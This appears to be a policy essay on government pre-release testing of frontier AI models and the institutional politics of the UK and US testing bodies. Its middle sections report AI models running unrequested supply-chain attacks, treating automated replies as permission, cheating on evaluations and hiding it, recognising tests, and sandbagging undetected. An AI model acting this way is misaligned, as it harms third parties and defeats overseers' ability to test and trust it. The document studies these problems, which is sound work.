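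The staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute has since promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off. OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review is sensible after such an incident, but it could leave testers with less access than before.

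In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov reports that the US centre developed them with the other two agencies, partly from its own experience of testing frontier models. They apply when an agent acts without instruction in a way that undermines the operator's rules or safeguards. The practices cover five phases:

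- preparing for an incident;
- detecting it, for example by watching for unexpected activity;
- responding, which includes shutting down the unwanted behaviour;
- recovering, with a check that containment works before the agents resume;
- reporting, including to the government.

In July, the British testers did well on response but badly on detection. The guidance is for frontier developers, though, and even they don't have to follow it.

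### The pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra

The July incident inspired a new test, which the institute ran on GPT-6 Astra before the public release on 3 September. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes the design. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In fact, other AI models generated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real system.

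According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The testers had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

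The system card, published almost four weeks before the institute's own account, gives a lower figure of 60 runs out of 499, or 12%. The institute may have changed the scenarios or the scoring in between. The system card also reports that when the testers ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in only two runs out of 500. That rate would still be worrying for a product that many people use, if Astra behaved the same way outside a simulation.

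Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI reported the findings in the system card and released the model, because its other tests showed Astra to be more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security limits. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from a security vendor, notes that the launch announcement left out the British findings. The announcement did include one of OpenAI's own results, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

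So the company's test and the government's test ranked the two models in opposite orders. Both results could be right, because the tests used different situations and a model can learn to respect one kind of boundary without respecting another. The disagreement is a good argument for outside testers who write their own scenarios, and a reason to doubt that either test measures how well Astra behaves in general.

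OpenAI launched Astra with a new system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions when customers let it use tools. The company says it based the system on monitoring it already used internally, and doesn't credit the institute.

### Changes to models and safeguards

The safeguard repairs of 2025 are still the best documented product changes from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic reported them, and the UK institute and NIST confirmed the collaborations. The repairs are also unusually good evidence that testing led to changes, because the companies described specific flaws that the testers found and the fixes that followed. When a company strengthens a safeguard around the time of a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, it might have done so anyway.

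There is also some evidence that safeguards have improved overall. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. Nobody has separated the institute's contribution to this improvement from that of the developers and their other testers. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker with the right skills.

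### Changes to releases

In 2026 developers or the American government delayed or restricted several important models. No finding by either testing body is known to have led to any of these decisions.

GPT-5.6 comes closest, because officials had access to the model before OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. However, there is no public account of a test result that worried them. The export controls on Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

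With GPT-6 Astra, the company's own tests came first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that internal evaluations and expert assessments led it to conclude on 6 August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and reports that it restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities because Astra had reached the critical level, which Fortune (2026) notes is part of an internal policy. OpenAI doesn't name the experts, so government testers could have contributed, but the company set the threshold and made the decision.

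OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The report appeared on 28 September, the day the UK institute published its results for GPT-6 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that OpenAI suspended the launch because of the same kind of problem as in GPT-6 Astra. The problems sound alike, and the British test may have helped OpenAI know what to look for. But the institute's published results are for a different model, and OpenAI is not known to have mentioned them as a reason.

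These cases suggest that a developer will delay releasing a valuable model if its own staff find a safety problem. They don't show how it would respond if only a government had found the problem.

### What limits the tests

Testers often have less time than they need. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6 Astra before launch, had three days, only two of them with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo concluded that its testing provided little evidence about Astra's behaviour either way, because the test was so short and the model often suspected it was being evaluated. When OpenAI released the model, the UK institute was still running follow-up experiments to find out whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it believed they weren't real. The answer greatly affects how alarming the results are.

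#### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that weren't targets, and probed the testing software for the answer. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating in its hacking tests and found that every model it checked had attempted it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These are minimum figures, because the checking model could have missed some attempts.

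Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. The institute therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It believes that no cheating has gone undetected, but it admits that this checking is slow and that rapid launches may leave too little time for it. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The institute published that case on 21 July, four days before the agents in the 122 runs began attacking real projects.

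Memorized training data can distort a score even when a model breaks no rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of browser vulnerabilities that the British and American governments had used to test Kimi K3 in July. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the vulnerabilities are old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it exploited a different one from memory.

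#### Recognising a test

Many models now notice that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra wrote that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. These figures exclude any suspicions that the models did not write down.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also attack freely because it thinks nothing is real, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The institute considered the second possibility for Astra but noted that, in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated and then taken unauthorised actions. Such actions can cause real harm even when the model believes nothing is real.

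A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without alerting monitors built to catch it, though only when researchers told it to. There is no sign that any model has done this in a government test, but a successful attempt would look like an ordinary low score.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The public record suggests that government tests have never delayed a release, but this is strong evidence only if outsiders would probably have heard about a delay.

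Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a government test has delayed at least one release. Let s be the chance that the public would know about it if it had. If nobody has reported such a case, and false reports are impossible, the probability becomes

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose p is 30%. If s, the chance of a delay becoming public, were 90%, silence would reduce p to about 4%. If s were 20%, silence would reduce p only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but s is probably low for short delays. Developers rarely announce launch dates far ahead, so a company could wait ten days to fix a flaw without anyone outside noticing. British ministers decline to comment on individual models, the American benchmarks are classified, and the US centre stopped releasing its reports.

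A long delay or a block would be much harder to hide. Customers noticed within hours when Anthropic disabled Fable 5, and journalists soon learned why. The lack of any report is therefore fairly good evidence that neither testing body has blocked a major model or delayed one by months. Governments also like to publicise their successes, so if the UK institute had prevented a dangerous launch, ministers would have had good reason to mention it, unless the details were secret or the developer objected.

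Some effects of testing would not appear even in the government's own files. A developer that expects a British team to attack its filters may strengthen them before handing over the model, and the testers would then find fewer flaws. A short list of findings could therefore mean that the tests achieve little, or that developers fix a lot because they expect to be tested. Researchers could tell which only by comparing how developers prepare models they expect a government to test with how they prepare other models, and the companies have not published the records needed to do this.

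## What happens when the state withdraws or changes the terms

A government can withdraw from testing without ending an agreement. It can leave the testing body short of money or staff, give that body's work to another agency, or stop publishing the results. No American administration appears to have ended a testing agreement with a developer, but the Trump administration has done something like each of these three things since 2025. Such withdrawals are easy to miss because a developer can truthfully say that it still shares its models with the government, even if the tests get shorter or the results are no longer published.

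### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. Its most demanding customers had switched to road transport, which left few people to press for improvements.

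Both sides of a testing agreement have these options. A developer that dislikes a test can argue with the testers or withhold its next model from testing, and a government that dislikes a developer's conduct can press for changes or stop testing. Exit is less useful to a government than to a customer who can buy elsewhere, because even after the government stops testing a model, it still has to deal with the consequences of the public using it.

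Staff can also choose between exit and voice. The two people who told the Associated Press about the US centre's new reporting arrangement had already left the government, but they asked for anonymity to protect colleagues who still worked there.

### Promises that a successor can undo

A promise is credible only if the person making it will still want to keep it later, or will have to. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out this problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, though, the public would be better off if everybody could use it freely, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

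Before testing a model, officials may promise to use what the developer shows them only to give feedback, but an alarming result tempts them to restrict the model. A developer who expects that will show them less.

Elections make the problem worse, because the officials who made the promise may have left office. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament can stop its successors from repealing a law. But a government can make its promises slower or more expensive to break. Repealing an American statute takes votes in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and breaking a contract can cost the state money.

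Ordinary public contracts rely on the second method. American federal contracts usually let the government end the deal whenever it chooses, which is called termination for convenience. The government pays for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work and the costs of winding up, but not the profit the contractor would have made on the rest. British private finance contracts for hospitals and schools were more generous. A public authority that ended one early, through no fault of the contractor, normally had to repay the lenders and compensate the investors for lost returns.

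Changing the rules can cost the state money too. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. It was free to change the law, but in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages for breach of contract.

Nothing public suggests that a developer would receive compensation if a government stopped testing. Any compensation would probably be too small to deter a government from stopping, since the developer has mostly spent staff time and built special versions of its models. A developer would probably gain more from terms that required officials to give notice, finish any test they had started, and keep the developer's secrets after the agreement ended.

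### How the American agreements survived a change of president

According to the Congressional Research Service, President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after that, presumably because they were separate arrangements with the two companies. In summer 2025, the centre's staff were attacking ChatGPT Agent to test its security.

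The agreements' survival is weak evidence that the government had made a credible commitment. Both sides still wanted the tests, and an agreement like this can last as long as they do. The agreements would have given the developers no obvious protection if the new administration had wanted to stop testing.

The centre's priorities changed more than its partners did. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that, early in 2025, managers told staff to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated and encouraged work that would strengthen America's global position in AI. The mandate that came with the centre's new name in June 2025 included evaluating "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition. The agreements it had renegotiated by May 2026 also reflected the administration's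 priorities, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers gained or lost.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers, but the announcement soon disappeared from its website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials told the centre to remove it while they completed the June 2026 order. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

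### Directors and money

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. Four days later the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Tom's Hardware reports that Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The next candidate from a frontier developer will presumably know what happened to him, and the centre needs people with this background.

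His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a department official's claim that the appointment had been temporary from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and had reportedly spent weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent post. If these accounts are right, Fall's departure is weaker evidence of turmoil at the centre than Burns's. But by 8 November, the administration still hadn't appointed a permanent director.

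A government can underfund a testing body by keeping its budget the same while its work grows. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the number of developers with announced agreements rose from two to five. Funding per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million, before accounting for inflation or the centre's other work.

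Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure, about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. This probably explains why Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times.

### Work moved and reports stopped

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out the June order. Given the Wall Street Journal's account, the centre's silence is more likely due to official policy than to a developer's veto or a lack of staff.

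Despite the general silence, the centre published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute on 23 July. Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese and already public, so publishing the results revealed nothing about an unreleased American product.

The June order also gave the NSA the power to decide which models count as covered. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had created a new group to do what the centre was already doing. A national-security memorandum published the same week left the centre out of its section on AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out that the Commerce Department was a named participant but the centre wasn't.

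Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more about cyberattacks than a small standards office does. But a civilian agency can share more with researchers and the public, and analysts told the Journal that this sharing would probably stop if security agencies gained more control. If money and staff moved to the NSA along with the cyber benchmarks, the centre would also have less of both for biological and chemical tests.

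The centre has kept some of its work. It continued to evaluate models internally, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing before deployment.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. They have had little success getting information from the administration on related matters. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

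A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, hasn't worked much better. The group reached an agreement with the administration in September, but Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents about the August framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Voice has been weak in these cases because the administration could ignore it with few consequences. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and gain committee subpoena power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

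### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to CNA's summary, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press described an informal reporting line to a White House office, which may be part of this plan or a looser arrangement.

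Supporters argue that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls on Anthropic's models lend some support to this. According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. But the controls came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, and the tests seem to have had little influence. Testers who report directly to those advisers might be more likely to be heard. Kratsios also told a House committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

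Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions and officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also make findings harsher, since an administration feuding with a developer might welcome a bad result for that company's model. Burns's removal suggests that such a feud has already affected who runs the centre.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but informal reporting would make a change hard to trace because nobody has to record who asked for it. The centre could reduce this risk by sending the same written result to the developer, the White House and, with secrets removed if necessary, the relevant committees in Congress. It would still keep most of the benefit of access to the president's advisers.

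### Bills to give the centre a legal basis

The main proposal is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill would write the centre's existing role into law and provide $20 million a year. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

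Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because House rules capped the amount at $20 million.

None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). There is no sign that the House has voted on H.R. 9363 since. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

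Legal status would protect the centre against some kinds of withdrawal better than others:

| Kind of withdrawal | American record | What a statute could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending an agreement | No known case | Require notice and reasons |
| Starving the testing body | Flat $10 million for three years; no permanent director since July 2026 | Authorise more money, though Congress must still vote to provide it |
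| Moving the work | Cyber benchmarking went to the NSA under the June 2026 order | Assign tasks to the centre by name |
| Ceasing to publish | Officials ordered a halt in June 2026 | Require regular public reports, with a classified annex |

A bill that only made the centre permanent would mainly prevent a president from abolishing it. The centre could still have a small budget, an acting director and no public reports.

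The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would send models to the NSA instead. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. This would protect companies from slow officials, but it would also let a later administration make the law almost useless by understaffing the reviewers.

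State laws could provide some protection if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have limited that protection by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

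### Who loses if the state leaves

In the invented bargaining example, the developer gets 7.5 from cooperation and the state gets 2.5. Without an agreement, they get 6 and 1. Each side therefore loses 1.5 if cooperation ends, which is 60% of the state's payoff but 20% of the developer's.

The state's threat to leave is not very believable in this example, because the state would lose as much as the developer by leaving. To improve its terms, the state needs a better alternative to joint testing. Suppose it could have its own experts study the public versions of models instead. Under the outside-option principle, this helps only if it is worth more to the state than the 2.5 it already gets. Even then, the state can never get more than 4 of the total of 10, because the developer can get 6 alone.

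| Value to the state of leaving for good | State gets | Developer gets | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | The threat changes nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | The developer gives up 0.5 to keep the state |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | The state leaves |

So a threat to leave influences the developer only if leaving is worth between 2.5 and 4 to the state. That seems unlikely for closed models before release, which the state can't test without the developer. It is more plausible for models with published weights, but the developer has less to offer in that case.

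A threat to block the launch, by contrast, reduces what the developer can get without an agreement. In the version of the example where this payoff falls from 6 to 2, the developer gets 5.5 by cooperating, so it would lose 3.5, or 64% of its payoff, if cooperation broke down. A breakdown would therefore hurt a developer much more if the government replaced testing with orders than if it simply lost interest.

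OpenAI's lobbying fits this reading. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company spoke to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI may simply value the centre's expertise. It may also prefer testing by a civilian body with no power over launches, rather than by national-security officials who might find a model risky and slow its deployment. Analysts raised that concern about the June order.

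The example includes only the developer and the state. Hospitals, banks and the public would bear much of the loss from an undetected flaw, and the officials who decided to withdraw might have left office by the time the harm occurred.

Who loses also depends on the kind of withdrawal. If a testing body runs short of staff, the developer gets less useful criticism. If the government only stops publishing, the developer still gets private feedback and loses little beyond some credibility, while customers, researchers and Congress lose most of what they learned from the tests. Developers therefore have much less reason to resist an end to publication than a loss of testing staff.

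### The British case

The UK institute has no firmer legal basis than the US centre, and ministers could presumably close it without asking Parliament. Yet it kept testing and publishing after Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024.

Transformer reports that the UK institute also got an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The lack of a statute or a permanent director therefore can't by itself explain why the American centre went quiet. The clearest difference is that American officials told their testers to stop publishing, and no British minister is known to have done the same. The UK institute's larger budget and staff, more than three times the centre's according to Transformer, also make it less vulnerable when one person leaves.

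The UK institute is also close to political power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer links such ties to the institute's influence across government. This supports the idea that closer contact with the White House could help the US centre. But the UK institute also publishes many of its results, so a prime minister who misrepresented them would risk being caught.

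Transformer adds that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by the American centre. The British institute's greater resources could explain the difference, or the American centre may have found vulnerabilities that it or the companies kept secret.

A British threat to stop testing would be even weaker than an American one. Developers could still use American testers, while Britain would lose its early view of models that its citizens will use anyway. A British statute could protect the institute from British ministers, but it couldn't stop the US government from asking developers to hold models back again, as it did in September 2026.

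## Which institutional theories fit the record

The UK institute and the US centre test many of the same companies' models, and neither has a statutory basis, yet the UK institute still publishes regularly while the US centre has mostly stopped. A good theory of testing should explain such differences and make predictions that could turn out wrong. Among the candidates from economics and political science, incomplete contract theory explains fairly well how developers treat their own models, and principal-agent theory explains how governments treat their own testers. Orchestration theory fits parts of the record, while responsive regulation and club theory fit worse. These theories grew out of work on subjects such as prisons, nursing homes and environmental standards, so their predictions about AI testing extend the original reasoning.

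### Incomplete contracts

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company, using prisons as their main example. A contract can set a price and describe the basic service, but it can't cover every situation. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract doesn't cover, a power economists call residual control rights.

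In the model, a prison manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society (B) and the cost of running the prison (C) are then:

- B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)
- C = C₀ − c(e)

Here b(e) is the quality lost through cost-cutting, c(e) is the money saved, and β(i) is the value of improvements after paying for them. A private contractor who hires fewer guards keeps all of c(e), and the contract is too vague for this to count as a breach. To earn anything from an improvement, the contractor has to renegotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. Apart from fixed amounts, the contractor therefore maximises

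c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The contractor would make the best choices for society if it subtracted b(e) and counted all of β(i). Because it doesn't, it cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A government employee needs permission for either kind of change and gets a smaller share of the gains, so the employee has less reason to attempt either.

Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and a testing agreement can too. Some of the gaps in these agreements may be deliberate, since CAISI described the May 2026 agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. Because the developer owns the model, the theory predicts that it will decide whatever the agreement leaves open and will do less testing where that saves time. This prediction would be wrong if developers regularly delayed launches to give testers longer, or if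 governments settled the open questions.

The British record mostly fits the theory. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra while the institute was still running follow-up experiments. Neither company broke any known binding term. The theory also holds for the state's own property, such as the test results that governments control. The US centre stopped publishing when American officials wanted it to.

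The developers' repairs fit the prison model less well. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers and fixed flaws the testers found, although no government paid for this. In the prison model, the government is the only possible customer, so the contractor has no reason to improve quality unless the government pays. A developer has millions of customers and gains directly from a better safeguard.

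The export controls on Fable 5 are a bigger problem for incomplete contract theory, because the US government took the release decision away from the model's owner. The theory can explain who decides under an agreement, but not when a state will use powers outside that agreement.

### Principal and agent

In principal-agent theory, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes how the principal pays the agent, monitors its work and punishes it for neglecting its duties. The usual problem is that the agent can do the job but has other goals. From the 1980s, for example, many municipalities hired private companies to run their water supplies. Many of these companies persistently spent too little on maintenance, and a lot of municipalities later took the service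 back.

Principal-agent theory fits the relationship between officials and the testing body better than the one between a government and a developer. No government gave OpenAI the authority to release models, so ending an agreement wouldn't take that authority away. Within the state, ministers or White House officials are the principals, and the testing body is their agent. If they want different things, the theory predicts that the principals will get their way. It would have counted against the theory if the US centre had kept publishing after officials told it to stop, or had kept a director the White House wanted to remove.

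Neither happened. The centre took down its announcement of the May agreements, largely stopped publishing its assessments, and lost Collin Burns as director days after his appointment. The theory fits these events well, but they are an easy test, since few theories would predict that a small office with no statute behind it could defy the White House. The British record adds little, because ministers have given the UK institute no known order that it could have resisted.

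An agent can also have several principals who compete to influence it, which economists call common agency. The US centre answers to the Commerce Department, takes instructions from White House offices and depends on Congress for money. Members of Congress wanted to know why the reports had stopped, but White House officials did not want them to resume. So far the officials have prevailed, probably because they can give the centre orders and replace its director immediately, whereas Congress works through annual budgets and hearings.

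### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator should start with persuasion, become tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate, and relax when it does. They draw partly on game theory and partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mining and pharmaceutical companies. Some managers he met cared mainly about money, others mainly about doing the job properly, and many about both. Companies chasing profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but a regulator who starts with punishment insults conscientious managers, who then cooperate less.

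*Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of sanctions. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator can move up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can rarely justify using it, and companies know this.

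For AI testing, the theory predicts graded steps between advice and prohibition. The June 2026 export controls don't fit that prediction, because there is no public record of a formal warning or a smaller penalty before them. Officials may, however, have warned Anthropic privately.

The way back down the pyramid fits much better than the way up, because the government restored access in stages as Anthropic made commitments. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 also looks like a middle step. But in a pyramid, harsher treatment follows bad conduct, and OpenAI had been cooperating with officials before the launch.

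The record also contradicts the prediction that a government will rarely use a drastic sanction when it lacks milder ones. The United States used one over a jailbreak whose seriousness was in dispute. It might now be able to rely on the threat alone. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague identified a group they called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on persuasion. Jeffrey Kessler's warning that his bureau had tools to restrict models sounds similar to this approach. The Australian data couldn't show whether such regulators got better results.

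Britain has only the bottom level of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which is persuasion. Their theory predicts that developers will take advantage of this when money is at stake, and the missing tests of some models are consistent with that. But most leading developers still share models with the UK institute, which is consistent with the theory's claim that companies also care about reputation and responsibility. A theory that allows for both motives is hard to refute unless someone states beforehand which will dominate.

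Another reason not to judge responsive regulation on the pyramid alone is that Braithwaite's website, under the heading *responsive regulation*, treats flexible listening as more fundamental. Even with that emphasis, the theory fits the export controls poorly, because Howard Lutnick's letter gave no reason for them.

### Orchestration

Abbott and colleagues developed the theory of orchestration for authorities that can't give orders. Such an authority looks for an intermediary, an organisation that already shares its goal, and supports it with money, guidance or public endorsement. The intermediary then influences the people or companies the authority wants to reach. Because the authority must choose intermediaries for their goals, it may end up with some that are willing but incapable. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation, but these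 groups achieved little because all sides of the conflict despised them.

The chapter *Orchestration* (2015) defines orchestration as both soft and indirect. That excludes much government testing of AI, because the testers deal directly with the developer. But a developer can be the intermediary if the state wants to influence the model's users. With Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, the government supplied expertise and the company policed conversations. Scale AI was also an intermediary, because it worked with the US centre on a chemistry benchmark and then ran it on other companies' models.

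Some of the theory's predictions fit the record. Abbott and colleagues argue that governments turn to orchestration when they lack power of their own, or when other politicians could block a formal scheme. Britain has no power to demand a model, and both Britain and the US began with agreements that needed no vote in a legislature. The theory also predicts that officials will want more binding control as an issue becomes more important to them. The US government moved in that direction in 2026. British ministers were also worried, but still had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

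Orchestration theory's prediction about what goes wrong fits the record less well. The theory predicts that the main problem will be helpers who are willing but incapable. Google was able to send the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but didn't.

Successful support can also make a helper less loyal. European governments supported their domestic banks' growth into national champions, and Abbott and colleagues report that many of these banks later lobbied to move supervision to the European level. Similarly, a developer whose safeguards improve with public help might need the testers less. There is no sign of that yet, and OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the US centre's power.

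### Voluntary clubs

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members meet standards that the law doesn't require and share a good reputation in return. One member's use of that reputation doesn't use it up, but the club can keep it from companies that haven't joined, even if they take the same measures. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, a non-governmental programme, improved compliance with government regulations.

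Applied to AI, the theory predicts a visible mark of membership that customers can understand. Members' names are public, at least for the US centre's agreements, but secrecy about the terms and the tested models makes it unclear what membership means. Companies can disclose some details themselves. For example, OpenAI confirmed that it had given the US government GPT-5.5 before release, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, a Romanian news report from May 2026.

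The August framework is even less useful as a mark, because nobody has published a list of participants. *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, suggested that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the government's check as "a seal of inspection". This was conjecture, published the day after the White House declared the framework final. To use the check that way, a bank would need to know which models had been through it, and preferably what happened to those that did badly.

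Clubs can also grow larger than their members would like. *Green Clubs*, a formal model of such programmes, describes a tension between the crowding found in ordinary clubs and the temptation to free-ride on public goods. If nearly every competitor belongs, membership does little to set a company apart, but the public gains when more companies meet the standard. After the US centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, an agreement with it no longer distinguished OpenAI or Anthropic from those rivals. Club theory can therefore better explain why a developer might want to join early than why it would stay once everyone else had joined.

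Nobody seems to have repeated Potoski and Prakash's comparison for AI testing. This would mean checking whether members' models had better safeguards than outsiders' similarly capable models, and few outsiders in the United States have such models.

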